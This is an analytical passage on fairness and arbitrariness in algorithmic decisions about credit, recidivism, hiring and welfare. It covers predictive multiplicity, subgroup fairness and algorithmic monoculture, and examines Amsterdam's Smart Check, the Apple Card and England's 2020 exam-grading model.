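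This shows how arbitrary a place on a shortlist can be. It does not show that the new ranking finds better employees, because nobody knows how the rejected candidates would have done. Nair and colleagues tested the method on artificial data, where they knew the true order, and it recovered that order better than single scores did. They also discussed a prototype with 30 recruiters, personnel specialists and policy makers, but did not test how candidates responded to it. The prototype had a separate table for the candidates the system was least certain about. One participant pointed out that recruiters might blame the uncertainty on the candidates rather than the system.

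## Why equal error rates say little about one person

The threshold formula needs each applicant's chance of repaying, but a score gives only the repayment rate of people with similar records. That rate depends on which facts the lender recorded and whom it counted as similar.

### One person, many rates

In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend. Of 17,542 releases, 39% were followed by a return to prison for a new crime within five years. The rate was 50% for people under 30, 38% for men and 37% for Spanish nationals. A 25-year-old Spanish man belongs to all these groups, and nothing in the data identifies one of these rates as his own risk.

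He could be compared only with other young Spanish men, then only with those who committed the same offence, but each step leaves fewer people to count. Women account for 655 of the releases. If young people and foreigners are as common among them as among everyone released, about 43 releases involved foreign women under 30. A rate near 50% based on 43 cases has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. Narrowing the group makes its members more like the person being judged but its rate less reliable, a trade-off that philosophers and statisticians call the reference class problem.

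His risk also depends on what counts as reoffending. RisCanvi counts a new prison sentence, while COMPAS, the American tool, counts a new arrest. Someone who is arrested and then acquitted has therefore reoffended under COMPAS but not under RisCanvi. Arrest rates also often differ between groups for reasons other than differences in crime.

The same thing happens in lending. Suppose two lenders consider the same 100 applicants. Lender A knows only whether each person has a steady job, and Lender B knows only whether each has a long credit history. Both lend to anyone with a score of at least 70%.

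| Steady job | Long credit history | People | Would repay | Would default | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 60 | 56 | 4 | approves | approves |
| yes | no | 15 | 10 | 5 | approves | refuses |
| no | yes | 15 | 10 | 5 | refuses | approves |
| no | no | 10 | 4 | 6 | refuses | refuses |

In a group of 100 applicants, Lender A gives the 75 with a steady job a score of 88%, because 66 of them would repay, and gives the other 25 a score of 56%. Lender B uses credit history instead and gives the same two scores to the same numbers of people. Each lender approves the 75 people with the higher score, refuses 14 of the 80 repayers, approves 9 of the 20 defaulters and makes the right decision about 77 people. If a second group of 100 looks the same, both lenders pass every test that compares the groups, with identical figures. Yet they make opposite decisions about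 30 people in each group, and 20 of those 30 would repay.

One lender knows only that an applicant has a steady job and gives her an 88% chance of repaying. Another knows only that her credit history is short and gives her 56%. A lender that knew both facts would give her 67%. All three scores are calibrated, meaning that among the people who receive each score, that percentage would repay. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) concludes that for many individuals the data do not determine a unique probability, and raises the question of what then justifies basing a serious decision on one.

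### Equally accurate models that give different answers

Lenders with the same data can still make different decisions, because many models may fit the data about equally well. When these models make conflicting predictions about the same people, researchers call it predictive multiplicity. They call the set of near-equal models the Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one crime.

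Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, use an example to show that equally accurate models can be wrong about different people. Of 100 people, 25 have neither of two features, 25 have both, 25 have only the first, and 25 have only the second. The task is to pick out everyone who has exactly one feature. A simple model that adds up points for each feature can get at most three of the four groups right. Four such models each get a different group wrong. Each is 75% accurate, but any two disagree about 50 people, and each of the 100 people gets a wrong answer from exactly one of the four.

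Accuracy limits how often two models can disagree about individuals. When they give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one must be wrong, so the share of people they disagree on cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Two models that are 95% accurate can disagree on at most 10% of people, while two that are 67% accurate, which is typical for predicting reoffending, could disagree on up to two-thirds.

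In each of eight American datasets on defendants and prisoners, Marx and colleagues found the linear model with the fewest errors, then searched for others whose error rate was at most one percentage point higher. Depending on the dataset, between 4% and 53% of people got a different answer from at least one of these other models than from the best one. In the main COMPAS dataset the figure was 44%, and switching to a single other model could change the answer for 17%. In a COMPAS dataset on violent crime, 73% of African-American defendants got conflicting answers, compared with 37% of white defendants.

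Picking the fairest of the near-equal models does not narrow the choice to one either. When Marx and colleagues chose among the COMPAS models by how equally accurate they were across racial groups, 102 were still practically tied.

A person counts towards the 44% even if just one model out of a vast number disagrees about her. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues measured how evenly the models split. They trained 101 models of the same type on random resamples of the COMPAS data and calculated, for each defendant, the chance that two of the models would agree. For about half of the defendants this was below 70%, which means that at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority. For nearly a quarter it was about 50%, which means that the models split almost evenly. On average, error rates differed fairly little between racial groups, and the arbitrariness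 was almost identical across the groups, so comparing them would not have revealed it.

In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) computed every small decision tree that was about as accurate as the best one on a version of the COMPAS data. The more than two million trees they found gave conflicting answers for 52% of people. Training just 500 trees in the ordinary way revealed conflicts for 48%, so a company could check for the problem with little computation.

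Singh and Castillo found much less disagreement in Catalonia. Their 78 models all gave the same answer for nearly 70% of the 1,881 people released in 2019, and two models picked at random agreed about the average person 91% of the time. The models weighted the facts very differently but mostly made the same mistakes. Singh and Castillo suggest this may be because they accepted only models with small gaps between groups and required every model to lower a prisoner's score for progress in rehabilitation. However, the models were only about 70% accurate after allowing for the different numbers of people who did and didn't reoffend, which means many people got a consistent but wrong answer.

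Small changes in the training data can also change a person's score. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two models to predict admission to a selective American university, one from a single year of applications and the other from two years. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* reports that the models were similarly accurate but placed 73% of 19,545 new applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Admissions officers saw one of the two placements, chosen at random. An applicant's chance of admission was 0.4 percentage points higher when officers saw the higher placement, but the difference was not statistically significant.

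This is encouraging, but only about 4% of these applicants got in, and the margin of error allows for an increase of about one percentage point, which would mean a quarter more admissions. The officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and the university did not set a cutoff score. A lender that automatically refuses everyone below 70% has nobody to correct for the difference.

Fairness audit results are unstable in the same way. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reports work by Ganesh and colleagues in which randomness in training made the measured gap between groups vary substantially from one training run to the next. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) cites evidence that requiring a model to meet group fairness criteria can make its answers about individuals more arbitrary.

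### Fair to two groups and unfair where they overlap

A lender can also approve two large groups at the same rate while treating parts of them very unequally. *Black Loans Matter* (Weber, Botros and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical bank that approves 80% of Black applicants from wealthy neighbourhoods and 20% from elsewhere. It approves 60% of white applicants comparable to the first group and 40% of those comparable to the second. If all four groups are the same size, the bank approves 50% of applicants of each race and passes a test of equal approval rates, but a Black applicant from a poorer neighbourhood has half the chance of a comparable white applicant. Researchers call this fairness gerrymandering. As Binns notes, a rule may pass separate checks on sex and race and still disadvantage Black women.

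*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a large dataset from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. Across all jobs, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 90%, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But US guidelines apply the rule to each job separately. For about 11% of the jobs with enough data to test, the rate for Black applicants was significantly below four-fifths of the most favoured group's, even after a correction for the number of tests. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to jobs that fell short.

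Checking more subgroups helps, but their number grows fast with each attribute. Ten yes-or-no attributes, each set to yes, no or ignored, give about 59,000 overlapping subgroups. If an auditor tested them all at the usual 5% level, nearly 3,000 would look unfairly treated by chance, even under a fair rule. Many would also contain too few people to test.

Multicalibration, a more systematic approach, requires a score to mean the same thing in each of a large collection of overlapping subgroups. An algorithm looks for a subgroup and a score at which the actual repayment rate differs from the score, corrects the scores there, and repeats until it finds no large gaps. If Lender A recorded credit histories, this procedure would find that only 67% of its job-holders with short histories repay, although their score is 88%, and would lower their score.

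Multicalibration cannot account for facts that nobody recorded. Among applicants with a steady job and a short history, it also cannot separate the 10 repayers from the 5 defaulters, because they all belong to the same subgroups. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* points out that, on any finite set of data, two multicalibrated models can still disagree substantially, so the same person may get different predictions.

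Another approach is to reconcile the models directly. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes a method that finds people for whom two models give very different predictions and moves those predictions closer together. The paper presents the method as an answer to what Black and colleagues call a "crisis of justifiability", in which a lender refuses someone whom another equally accurate model would approve.

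Reconciling the scores does not necessarily help applicants, though. If Lenders A and B pooled their data, they would agree on a score of 67% for anyone with only a steady job or only a long history, and both would refuse them. The decisions would be easier to justify, but the number of the 80 repayers who could not borrow from either lender would rise from 4 to 24.

### When every firm gives the same answer

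Disagreement between models can therefore help someone who has just been refused, since another firm may accept her. She loses that chance when firms rely on one shared score, as many lenders do. In the example, if Lender B adopted Lender A's model, the number of repayers who couldn't borrow anywhere would rise from 4 to 14, although neither lender's error rates would change.

*Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) takes up an argument by Creel and Hellman, who think that this is the real problem with arbitrary algorithms. After considering several meanings of "arbitrary", they use the word for a rule that serves the firm's own aims badly. A lender with such a rule loses money, but it has no duty to applicants to make money efficiently, so one arbitrary refusal doesn't usually wrong anyone. A lender that refuses people because of their race does wrong them, but the wrong is discrimination rather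 than arbitrariness. An employer that ignores the criteria it advertised may also wrong applicants, because it has broken a promise.

If the same rule governs a whole sector, it can shut a person out of work or credit altogether. Creel and Hellman argue that a harm this large needs a justification, whoever suffers it. A rule that does not serve the firms' own aims has no justification, and profit may not be enough to justify one that does. The usual group fairness criteria do not prevent this harm, because a rule can meet any of them and still misjudge the same people every time.

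Their argument is persuasive for private lenders and employers, who can largely choose their own criteria, but less reassuring about public bodies. A benefits office must follow legal criteria and has no competitors, so a single arbitrary refusal can shut the claimant out completely.

The pymetrics records are the best evidence so far of how often the same person is rejected repeatedly. Bommasani and colleagues followed 3.4 million people who applied for 1,746 jobs at 156 employers. Pymetrics recommended against 42% of applications on average, and employers typically rejected those people without looking further. Of the people who applied for ten jobs, 4% were recommended for none of them. If each application had an independent 42% chance of failure, only about 2 in 10,000 would fail all ten times. That comparison is too simple, because some jobs are harder to get than others, but Bommasani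 and colleagues also found more repeated rejection than chance would produce.

They then ran each applicant's game results through all the models. Every applicant would have passed at least one. But applicants would have had to apply for 25 jobs each before fewer than 1 in 1,000 were rejected for all of them, compared with 10 jobs if the decisions were independent.

Repeated rejection does not prove repeated error. If the games measure something that employers need, weak candidates will be correctly rejected again and again, but the study did not test whether the games measure such a thing. Bommasani and colleagues also compared their results with an earlier study, which sent 83,000 applications to large American firms and found a pattern consistent with independent decisions. But the researchers in that study had deliberately made their fictitious applicants similar, so one would expect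 less repeated rejection. Most people in the pymetrics data applied only once, so few of them were repeatedly rejected there, though they may have applied elsewhere.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) objects that a shared algorithm need not shut anyone out. If firms rank candidates in the same order and have a fixed number of jobs, the first firm takes the top candidates and the next firm chooses from the rest. If there are jobs for 90% of candidates, 10% will be left without one whether or not the firms share an algorithm, though sharing one changes who they are.

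This works for firms that hire down a list until they fill their jobs. It does not work for lenders with a fixed threshold, who will all refuse a person with a score of 65% no matter how many others they have approved. The pymetrics recommendations also used a fixed threshold. Even with a ranking, the same people would be at the bottom each time they looked for work.

Requiring firms to buy from different suppliers may not be enough to prevent this. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) hypothesizes that outcomes become more alike whenever systems share components. Rival products may well share data, since suppliers have few sources to choose from.

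### Averaging, abstaining and drawing lots

The simplest remedy for arbitrary answers is to train many models and use the majority's decision. Cooper and colleagues found that this made predictions more accurate. On most of the standard datasets it also brought group error rates close together without any fairness adjustment, which suggests that many reported gaps came from relying on one or a few unstable models. But if 51 models favour an applicant and 50 do not, she gets a loan because of a single vote. Voting makes that result repeatable without giving her a better reason for it. If all lenders use majority votes from models trained on similar data, they will tend to refuse the same people.

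A system can decline to decide when its models disagree. Cooper and colleagues had their system abstain if the chance of two models agreeing was below 75%. On a census dataset used to predict income, its predictions would have been wrong for about 40% of the people it set aside, compared with 8% of those it classified. But on the COMPAS data, it would have set aside almost half the defendants. Averaging the models' predictions before checking agreement reduces the number of people set aside but allows more errors.

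Frohnapfel and colleagues want a person to look at such cases. They argue that this fits the EU's AI Act, which requires suppliers of high-risk systems to document accuracy "for specific persons". The clause also mentions groups of persons, so a supplier could argue that group figures are enough. A reviewer with the same file as the models has little more to base a decision on unless she can ask for new information.

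Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the near-equal models produces, much as the law gives defendants the benefit of the doubt. In their test, this method wrongly predicted reoffending for 28% of the people who stayed out of prison, compared with 43% for a typical single model. But it missed 31% of those who did reoffend, up from 17%. Overall it did better than averaging the models or picking one at random, partly because most people do not reoffend, so a lenient guess is usually right.

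A lender could do the same by approving anyone whom either model would approve. In the two-lender example, it would make 90 loans per 100 applicants instead of 75, and wrongly refuse 4 people instead of 14. It would also approve 14 defaulters instead of 9, and if its costs match its 70% threshold, its profit would fall by about 4%. This is the most generous of the remedies for people near the threshold.

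Creel and Hellman prefer to add some randomness, so that one algorithm's mistakes do not affect the same person everywhere. A lender might approve everyone with a high score, refuse everyone with a very low one, and draw lots among the close cases. This resembles the trial approvals in *Humble Machines*, but the purpose is to spread out the refusals rather than to learn who repays.

Suppose 200 people have scores spread evenly between 69% and 71%, and the lender has money for 100 of them. If it picks the top 100, about 70.5 will repay on average, compared with about 70 if it draws lots. The lottery adds about half a default per 100 loans, because the scores barely distinguish these people.

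Under the strict rule, an applicant with a score of 69.5% is refused, and if five lenders use the same score, all five refuse her. If each lender instead holds its own lottery and gives her even odds, the chance that all five refuse her is 1 in 32. This improvement depends on the draws being separate. If the five lenders shared the result of one draw, losing it would shut her out of all five, just as the shared score does under the strict rule.

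The reason for her refusal changes too. The lender can truthfully tell her that she lost a draw among people it could not tell apart, which is less insulting than telling her she is too risky. An applicant with a score of 70.5% is worse off, since she would have got the loan under the strict rule. The lender can reply that an equally accurate model might have put her at 69.5%, but she may accept that and still be annoyed.

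The lottery does not correct misplaced distrust. About 140 of the 200 people would repay, and the lender still refuses about 70 of them. A careful borrower can complain that her reliability counted for nothing. Creel and Hellman consider a similar complaint, that a random refusal fails to take a person's interests seriously, and answer that a lender may have a good reason to choose a lottery because it is fair. That explains why the lender drew lots, but an applicant who would have repaid may think it should have tried harder to find out whether she would.

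She can also ask why there has to be a lottery at all. An employer with one job and twenty equally good candidates must turn nineteen away, and a lottery is a reasonable way to choose. A bank that has the money to lend to everyone near the threshold could approve them all, so to justify a lottery it would need to show that doing so costs too much. A benefits office has an even weaker case for a lottery, because a claimant who meets the legal conditions is entitled to the money. If the office is unsure whether she meets them, it should look into her claim.

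People may not welcome lotteries even where they make sense. According to Singh and Castillo, Meyer and colleagues (2025) found that people often view randomisation poorly. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* cites Meyer and colleagues as finding that people also think it unfair when their case depends on which of the equally good models is used. Applicants who object to both would presumably prefer a lender that gives them the benefit of the doubt.

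## Three systems checked for fairness and still rejected: Amsterdam, the Apple Card and England's 2020 exam grades

People complained about three automated systems even though someone had checked how each one treated different groups. One picked out welfare applications for investigation in Amsterdam, another set credit limits for the Apple Card, and the third graded English students after the government cancelled their exams in 2020. The checks found no discrimination in the Apple Card or the exam grades. Amsterdam's model passed the city's test before the city used it on live applications, but not afterwards.

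### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing its model, called Smart Check, in 2019. That year, as Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts, the public learned that the Dutch national government had been using an algorithm to draw up risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. Over six years officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families in debt and pushed some into poverty, and the government resigned in 2021. Amsterdam's officials hoped to show that a city could check for fraud while treating people fairly.

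A caseworker in Amsterdam reads every welfare application and can pass suspicious ones to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant to city hall or turn up at her home. In more than half of these investigations, they find no wrongdoing. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser and former fraud investigator, said this can mean that the city has "wrongly harassed people". Selecting someone who did nothing wrong is a wrongful flag. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first look and flag fewer people, with more of the flags justified.

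The model could flag an application but not refuse it. According to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether the flag made sense, a second would investigate and a third would decide. An applicant whose papers were in order would probably still get her money after a delay and an inspection of her private life, so the model's main effect on her would be that she was treated as a suspect.

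Smart Check gave each application a risk score based on 15 features, including the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. It was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so people can see what raised or lowered a score. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to the investigators.

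The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes some problems with these records. The city admitted that judging whether an application had been worth investigating was partly a matter of opinion, so the model could learn the caseworkers' prejudices. The records also covered only people already chosen for investigation. More than half of the cases were labelled worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

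### Choosing what to make equal

The city compared the model's mistakes across groups, and had to decide which mistakes to count and what to divide them by. Lighthouse Reports worked out four measures for the first version of the model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
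| Chance of a flag for someone with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants did worse on the last because a flag against a Dutch person was more likely to be a mistake. Fairness measures usually disagree in this way when base rates differ. The table implies that investigators considered 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the others worth investigating.

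The city chose to equalise the second measure, the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. Officials had considered how an investigation without cause affects people and wanted to spread that burden evenly. They decided against equalising the share of flags that were wrong because they thought this measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

This is a humane reason, but the measure doesn't quite match it, because it divides the wrongful flags by everyone in the group, including the people whose applications did need investigating. Suppose the city had brought the share to 14% in both groups. The 53% of Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate would each have had a 26% chance of being wrongly flagged. Only 40% of foreign applicants had nothing to investigate, so the same share of wrongful flags would have fallen on fewer people, each with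 a 35% chance. The groups would have been equal by the city's test, but a blameless foreign applicant would still have run a clearly higher risk than a blameless Dutch one.

### The correction and the pilot

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators then rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also measured its caseworkers in the same way and found that they had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

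To correct the model, the analysts changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among cases not worth investigating, they did the reverse. This made features associated with a non-Western nationality weaker evidence against an applicant, although the model did not use nationality itself.

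On the available data, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. But the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. So did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city hadn't looked at. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned in a letter that the model might still treat particular subgroups unfairly, such as women with a migration background.

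The city then tried the model on live applications in 2023. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June through August, and the Algorithm Register lists it as April through July, with an end date in September. The city's own account, on openresearch.amsterdam, gives April through August. All three periods include June and July.

Lighthouse Reports found that the bias had reversed. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. It also sent more people to investigators than before, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than the caseworkers'. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold for flagging was too low because the model had learned from records in which problems were far more common than among ordinary applicants. A higher threshold would have fixed the excess referrals but not the reversed bias.

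The city gives a more favorable account, saying that the model performed better than the old method, with fewer wrongful flags, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The analysis may indeed have been inconclusive. Nearly 1,600 applications went through the model. If half came from women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, the reported gap would mean that it wrongly flagged 12.2% of the women. A difference that size would turn up by chance about one time in six even if the model treated both sexes alike. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told reporters that the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate, and he wanted perhaps another year to find out.

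Rutger Groot Wassink, Amsterdam's alderman for social affairs, announced in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot, and the city council agreed in April 2024. (Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end to autumn 2024, which conflicts with the newsroom's own fuller account.) He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm that turned out to contain "enormous bias".

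The claim that Smart Check was statistically fair needs qualifying. For about a year, the corrected model met the city's chosen fairness measure for nationality on past applications, but nobody could show that it did so on live ones.

### What the Participation Council objected to

Before any of this, the city had consulted the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people, including benefit recipients and their advocates. City staff presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021 and met with it twice more. The members' criticism led the city to use fewer features and to drop age, but in March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it.

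The letter came two months before the test that revealed the first model's bias, although by the city's account staff had already presented some bias analysis to the Council in late 2021. One of the Council's objections, to treating someone's year of birth as a sign of fraud, was about discrimination. Its other objections did not depend on what the tests found. It thought the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without enough openness or democratic control, and it called this use of everybody's personal data "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications are fraudulent.

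At a fraud rate of 3%, 48 of 1,600 applications would be fraudulent. Suppose a model caught all 48, which no real model would, and flagged only 5% of the other 1,552. It would still wrongly flag 78 applications, so most of the people it sent to the investigators would have done nothing wrong, even if its error rates were identical in every group.

The city had an answer to the Council's objection. It has to check applications somehow, and caseworkers were already sending people to investigators who mostly found nothing, so a model that made fewer such mistakes would have reduced the intrusion. The city also projected that Smart Check would save it €2.4 million and spare up to 125 people a year from debt collection, because people who receive benefits in error have to repay them. But the argument depended on the model being better than the caseworkers, and the pilot gave little sign that it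 was.

After Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said stopping was therefore "a bit like no decision." Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically.

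This is a strong reply to Groot Wassink, who gave possible discrimination as his reason, but a much weaker one to the Council. When reporters asked Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, about discrimination in the existing process, she said, "But we have always said that". She and other advocates wanted the city to address other problems: benefits that had not kept up with the cost of living, the need to document every change in circumstances, and the distrust they felt from officials. Neither an unbiased model nor an unbiased caseworker would have dealt with any of these. The city partly agreed. A spokesperson said that it had tried for years to base its policy on trust but that the national welfare system "creates distrust and obliges municipalities to punish".

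The city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024. Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) attributes the decision to an evaluation that found the arrangement was not working properly, and promises a new one.

### The Apple Card

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched a credit card, the Apple Card, in August 2019. Goldman Sachs decided who got one and how much they could borrow. That November a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses own most property in common. He blamed sex discrimination. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, replied that the same thing had happened to him and his wife. He added that it was "Hard to get to a human for a correction though" (tweet quoted in PaymentsJournal's *Holy Algorithm Apple Card Shines with NY Banking Examiner*).

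The New York State Department of Financial Services looked for the two kinds of discrimination that American lending law recognises, and published its findings in *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). Disparate treatment means deliberately using a forbidden characteristic such as sex, and disparate impact means applying a neutral-looking policy that produces unequal results. To check for disparate treatment, the investigators read several thousand pages of records and interviewed witnesses. To check for disparate impact, they ran a regression on the decisions about nearly 400,000 New York applicants, which estimates whether being a woman affects the decision when the other facts about an applicant are held constant.

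They found no evidence of either kind. Women and men with equivalent credit records got similar results. The bank could also explain its decision about every person who had complained to the regulator, citing factors such as income, debts, missed payments and credit score.

The regression tested whether the bank treated a woman differently from a man *with the same record*, which is a narrower question than many people had in mind. Spouses who share their finances often have different records. In some couples, only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had one. If wives are less often named on mortgages, a bank that rewards mortgage payments will tend to give women lower limits, and a regression that takes account of mortgages will show no discrimination. The regulator did not publish average limits for men and women, so readers can't tell whether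 this happened. It did acknowledge that credit scores can comply with the law and still perpetuate past discrimination.

The complaints were about more than sex discrimination. Customer service staff could not explain the credit limits. The law didn't require the bank to explain them either, because a lender must give reasons for refusing credit but not for setting a low limit. A customer who disagreed with her limit had to wait six months to ask for a change. Couples believed that sharing finances entitled them to equal terms, which the regulator called a common misconception. The card also didn't allow one spouse to use the other's account, which would have got round the problem.

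Nearly all the people who complained to the regulator about the Apple Card did so because earlier credit applications had led them to expect better. The regulator pointed out that they are a poor sample of people who have trouble getting credit. Someone who always gets a low limit would have had less reason to be surprised by this one, and would probably have had fewer Twitter followers to tell about it.

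Within days of the tweets, the bank reviewed both couples' files again, raised the two women's limits to match their husbands' and abolished the six-month wait. Either the original limits were right and the bank gave way to publicity, or they were too low and the wait had prevented a review that could have shown this at the start. The regulator concluded that the bank could have reviewed limits sooner than it first allowed, and that a quicker procedure would have given customers "a greater sense of fair treatment".

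Apple and Goldman Sachs later published an explanation of how the bank sets its terms. They also started a programme that gives some refused applicants a list of steps that lead to approval if completed, such as reducing their debts or paying on time. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had joined it and nearly 5,000 had got a card.

### England's 2020 exam grades

A levels are the exams that English students usually take at 18, and universities offer places on the condition that applicants get particular grades. When the pandemic made exams impossible in 2020, the government told the exam regulator, Ofqual, to award grades another way and keep results similar to earlier years'. Ofqual asked schools for the grade each student would most probably have got, and for a ranking of the students in each subject.

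The teachers' grades were generous. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) reports that using them would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest, from 7.7% to 13.9% in a single year. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how students would do on a good day. Ofqual also worried that some schools had been more generous than others, so a student with a cautious teacher would lose out to an equally good student with an optimistic one.

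It therefore used a model that predicted how many of each grade a school would have got in a subject, based on the school's results in that subject in previous years and adjusted for how well the 2020 students had done in earlier exams. The model then assigned those grades in the order teachers had ranked the students. If it predicted two As, six Bs and twelve Cs for a class of 20 and the teacher had given five As, the top two students would get As and the other three would drop to a B. If it predicted no As, even the best student in the class could not get one, however good she was.

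Small classes had too few past results to predict from, so Ofqual used the teachers' grades for classes of five or fewer. For classes of between five and 15, it combined the teachers' grades with the statistical predictions.

Ofqual then checked for bias by comparing about 470,000 of the new grades, in 30 subjects, with the exam results of 2018 and 2019. It broke the results down by sex, ethnicity, first language, special educational needs, eligibility for free school meals and how deprived the student's neighbourhood was. It also ran regressions to allow for students' earlier exam results. In mathematics, for example, boys' grades were higher than those of similar girls by about a third of a grade in 2018, half a grade in 2019 and about a third of a grade in 2020. Across the analyses, the changes were about as big as those between the two earlier years, and Ofqual found no evidence that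 the process had introduced bias.

This test measured whether the gaps between groups had changed, not whether they were small or justified. A method that reproduces each school's past results is more likely to pass such a test. It was still worth doing because teachers supplied the rankings and might have favoured some groups. The results suggest that on the whole they did not.

That comparison did not cover the type of school a student attended, but Ofqual reported those figures separately. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at independent schools, which charge fees, and by 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. Ofqual pointed out that such changes vary between types of school in any year. The most likely explanation for a gap this large is that independent schools have more small classes, where teachers' generous grades stood. Subjects show the same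 pattern. In German, which most schools teach to a handful of students, the share of A grades rose by 13.3 points, while in sociology it rose by 0.2.

Ofqual had foreseen this. It could have marked large classes down further to offset the leniency towards small ones, but that would have left students in large classes worse off than in a normal year, so it let the small classes gain. Students in large classes did no worse than in earlier years, but they were at a disadvantage when competing with students from small classes for the same university places.

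The model lowered 39% of the teachers' A-level grades, about 281,000 of them, including about 25,000 by two grades or more. It raised 2%. Ofqual stressed that 96% of final grades were the same as the teacher's or within one grade of it. When it tested its methods on the 2019 results, more than 90% of the predictions were right to within a grade in 51 of 55 subjects. That is respectable for a national set of results, but a student whose university place depended on an A could lose it by getting a B, which still counted as within one grade.

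Many of the lowered grades must have been fair, since teachers had been too generous overall, but no one can say which ones because nobody sat the exams.

The results came out on 13 August 2020. Students protested that the model had judged them by their schools' records instead of their own work, and four days later the government abandoned the calculated grades. According to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), each student received the teacher's grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher. This gave everyone the benefit of the doubt, as Singh and Castillo proposed for prisoners. It also led to the near doubling of top grades that the model was meant to prevent, and put students with cautious teachers at a disadvantage to those with generous ones.

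### What a comparison of groups could not give them

The exam students wanted someone to look at them as individuals, since a grade could fall because of what earlier students at the same school had scored. The Apple Card couples wanted nearly the opposite. The bank had judged each spouse on their own credit record, and the couples thought it should have judged them as a household.

Both complaints were about which facts counted. Somebody decides whether last year's students should affect this year's grade, or a husband's mortgage his wife's credit limit, before the model produces any results, and a group test compares those results afterwards. The regulator even took the bank's choice as given, since its regression tested whether women fared worse than men with the same records. In Amsterdam, the Participation Council did influence the choice of facts, getting age removed from the model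 by arguing that using age was wrong in itself.

The Council's main demand went further, asking the city not to screen people in this way at all. Comparing error rates can show that a city spreads its suspicion evenly, but not how much suspicion there should be. The Council's opposition also does not show how applicants would have felt about being flagged. It spoke for benefit recipients in advance, and no survey of people flagged by Smart Check seems to exist.

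Apple Card customers also wanted a reason for their credit limit and someone with the power to reconsider it. They might have minded a low limit much less if they had got both on the first day. That would not have satisfied everyone, and a good explanation of the exam model might well have made students angrier, since grades were often lowered because the school had done worse in the past.

The entrepreneur accused the bank of discrimination and the regulator found none, but he still had grounds for complaint. He also objected to a baffling credit limit, a customer service agent who could not help and a six-month wait, all of which were legal. People who feel badly treated have some reason to describe it in terms that an authority can act on, and they may also sincerely suspect discrimination when nobody will tell them what happened.

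Group tests seem to have decided only one of the three disputes. England's exam model passed one and was still dropped, and the Apple Card's clean result came more than a year after the bank had raised the two limits. Amsterdam ended Smart Check when officials could no longer say that it treated groups equally, 20 months after the Council had asked them to stop for other reasons. If the pilot's figures had been better, the city would probably have carried on without answering the Council's question about the 3%.

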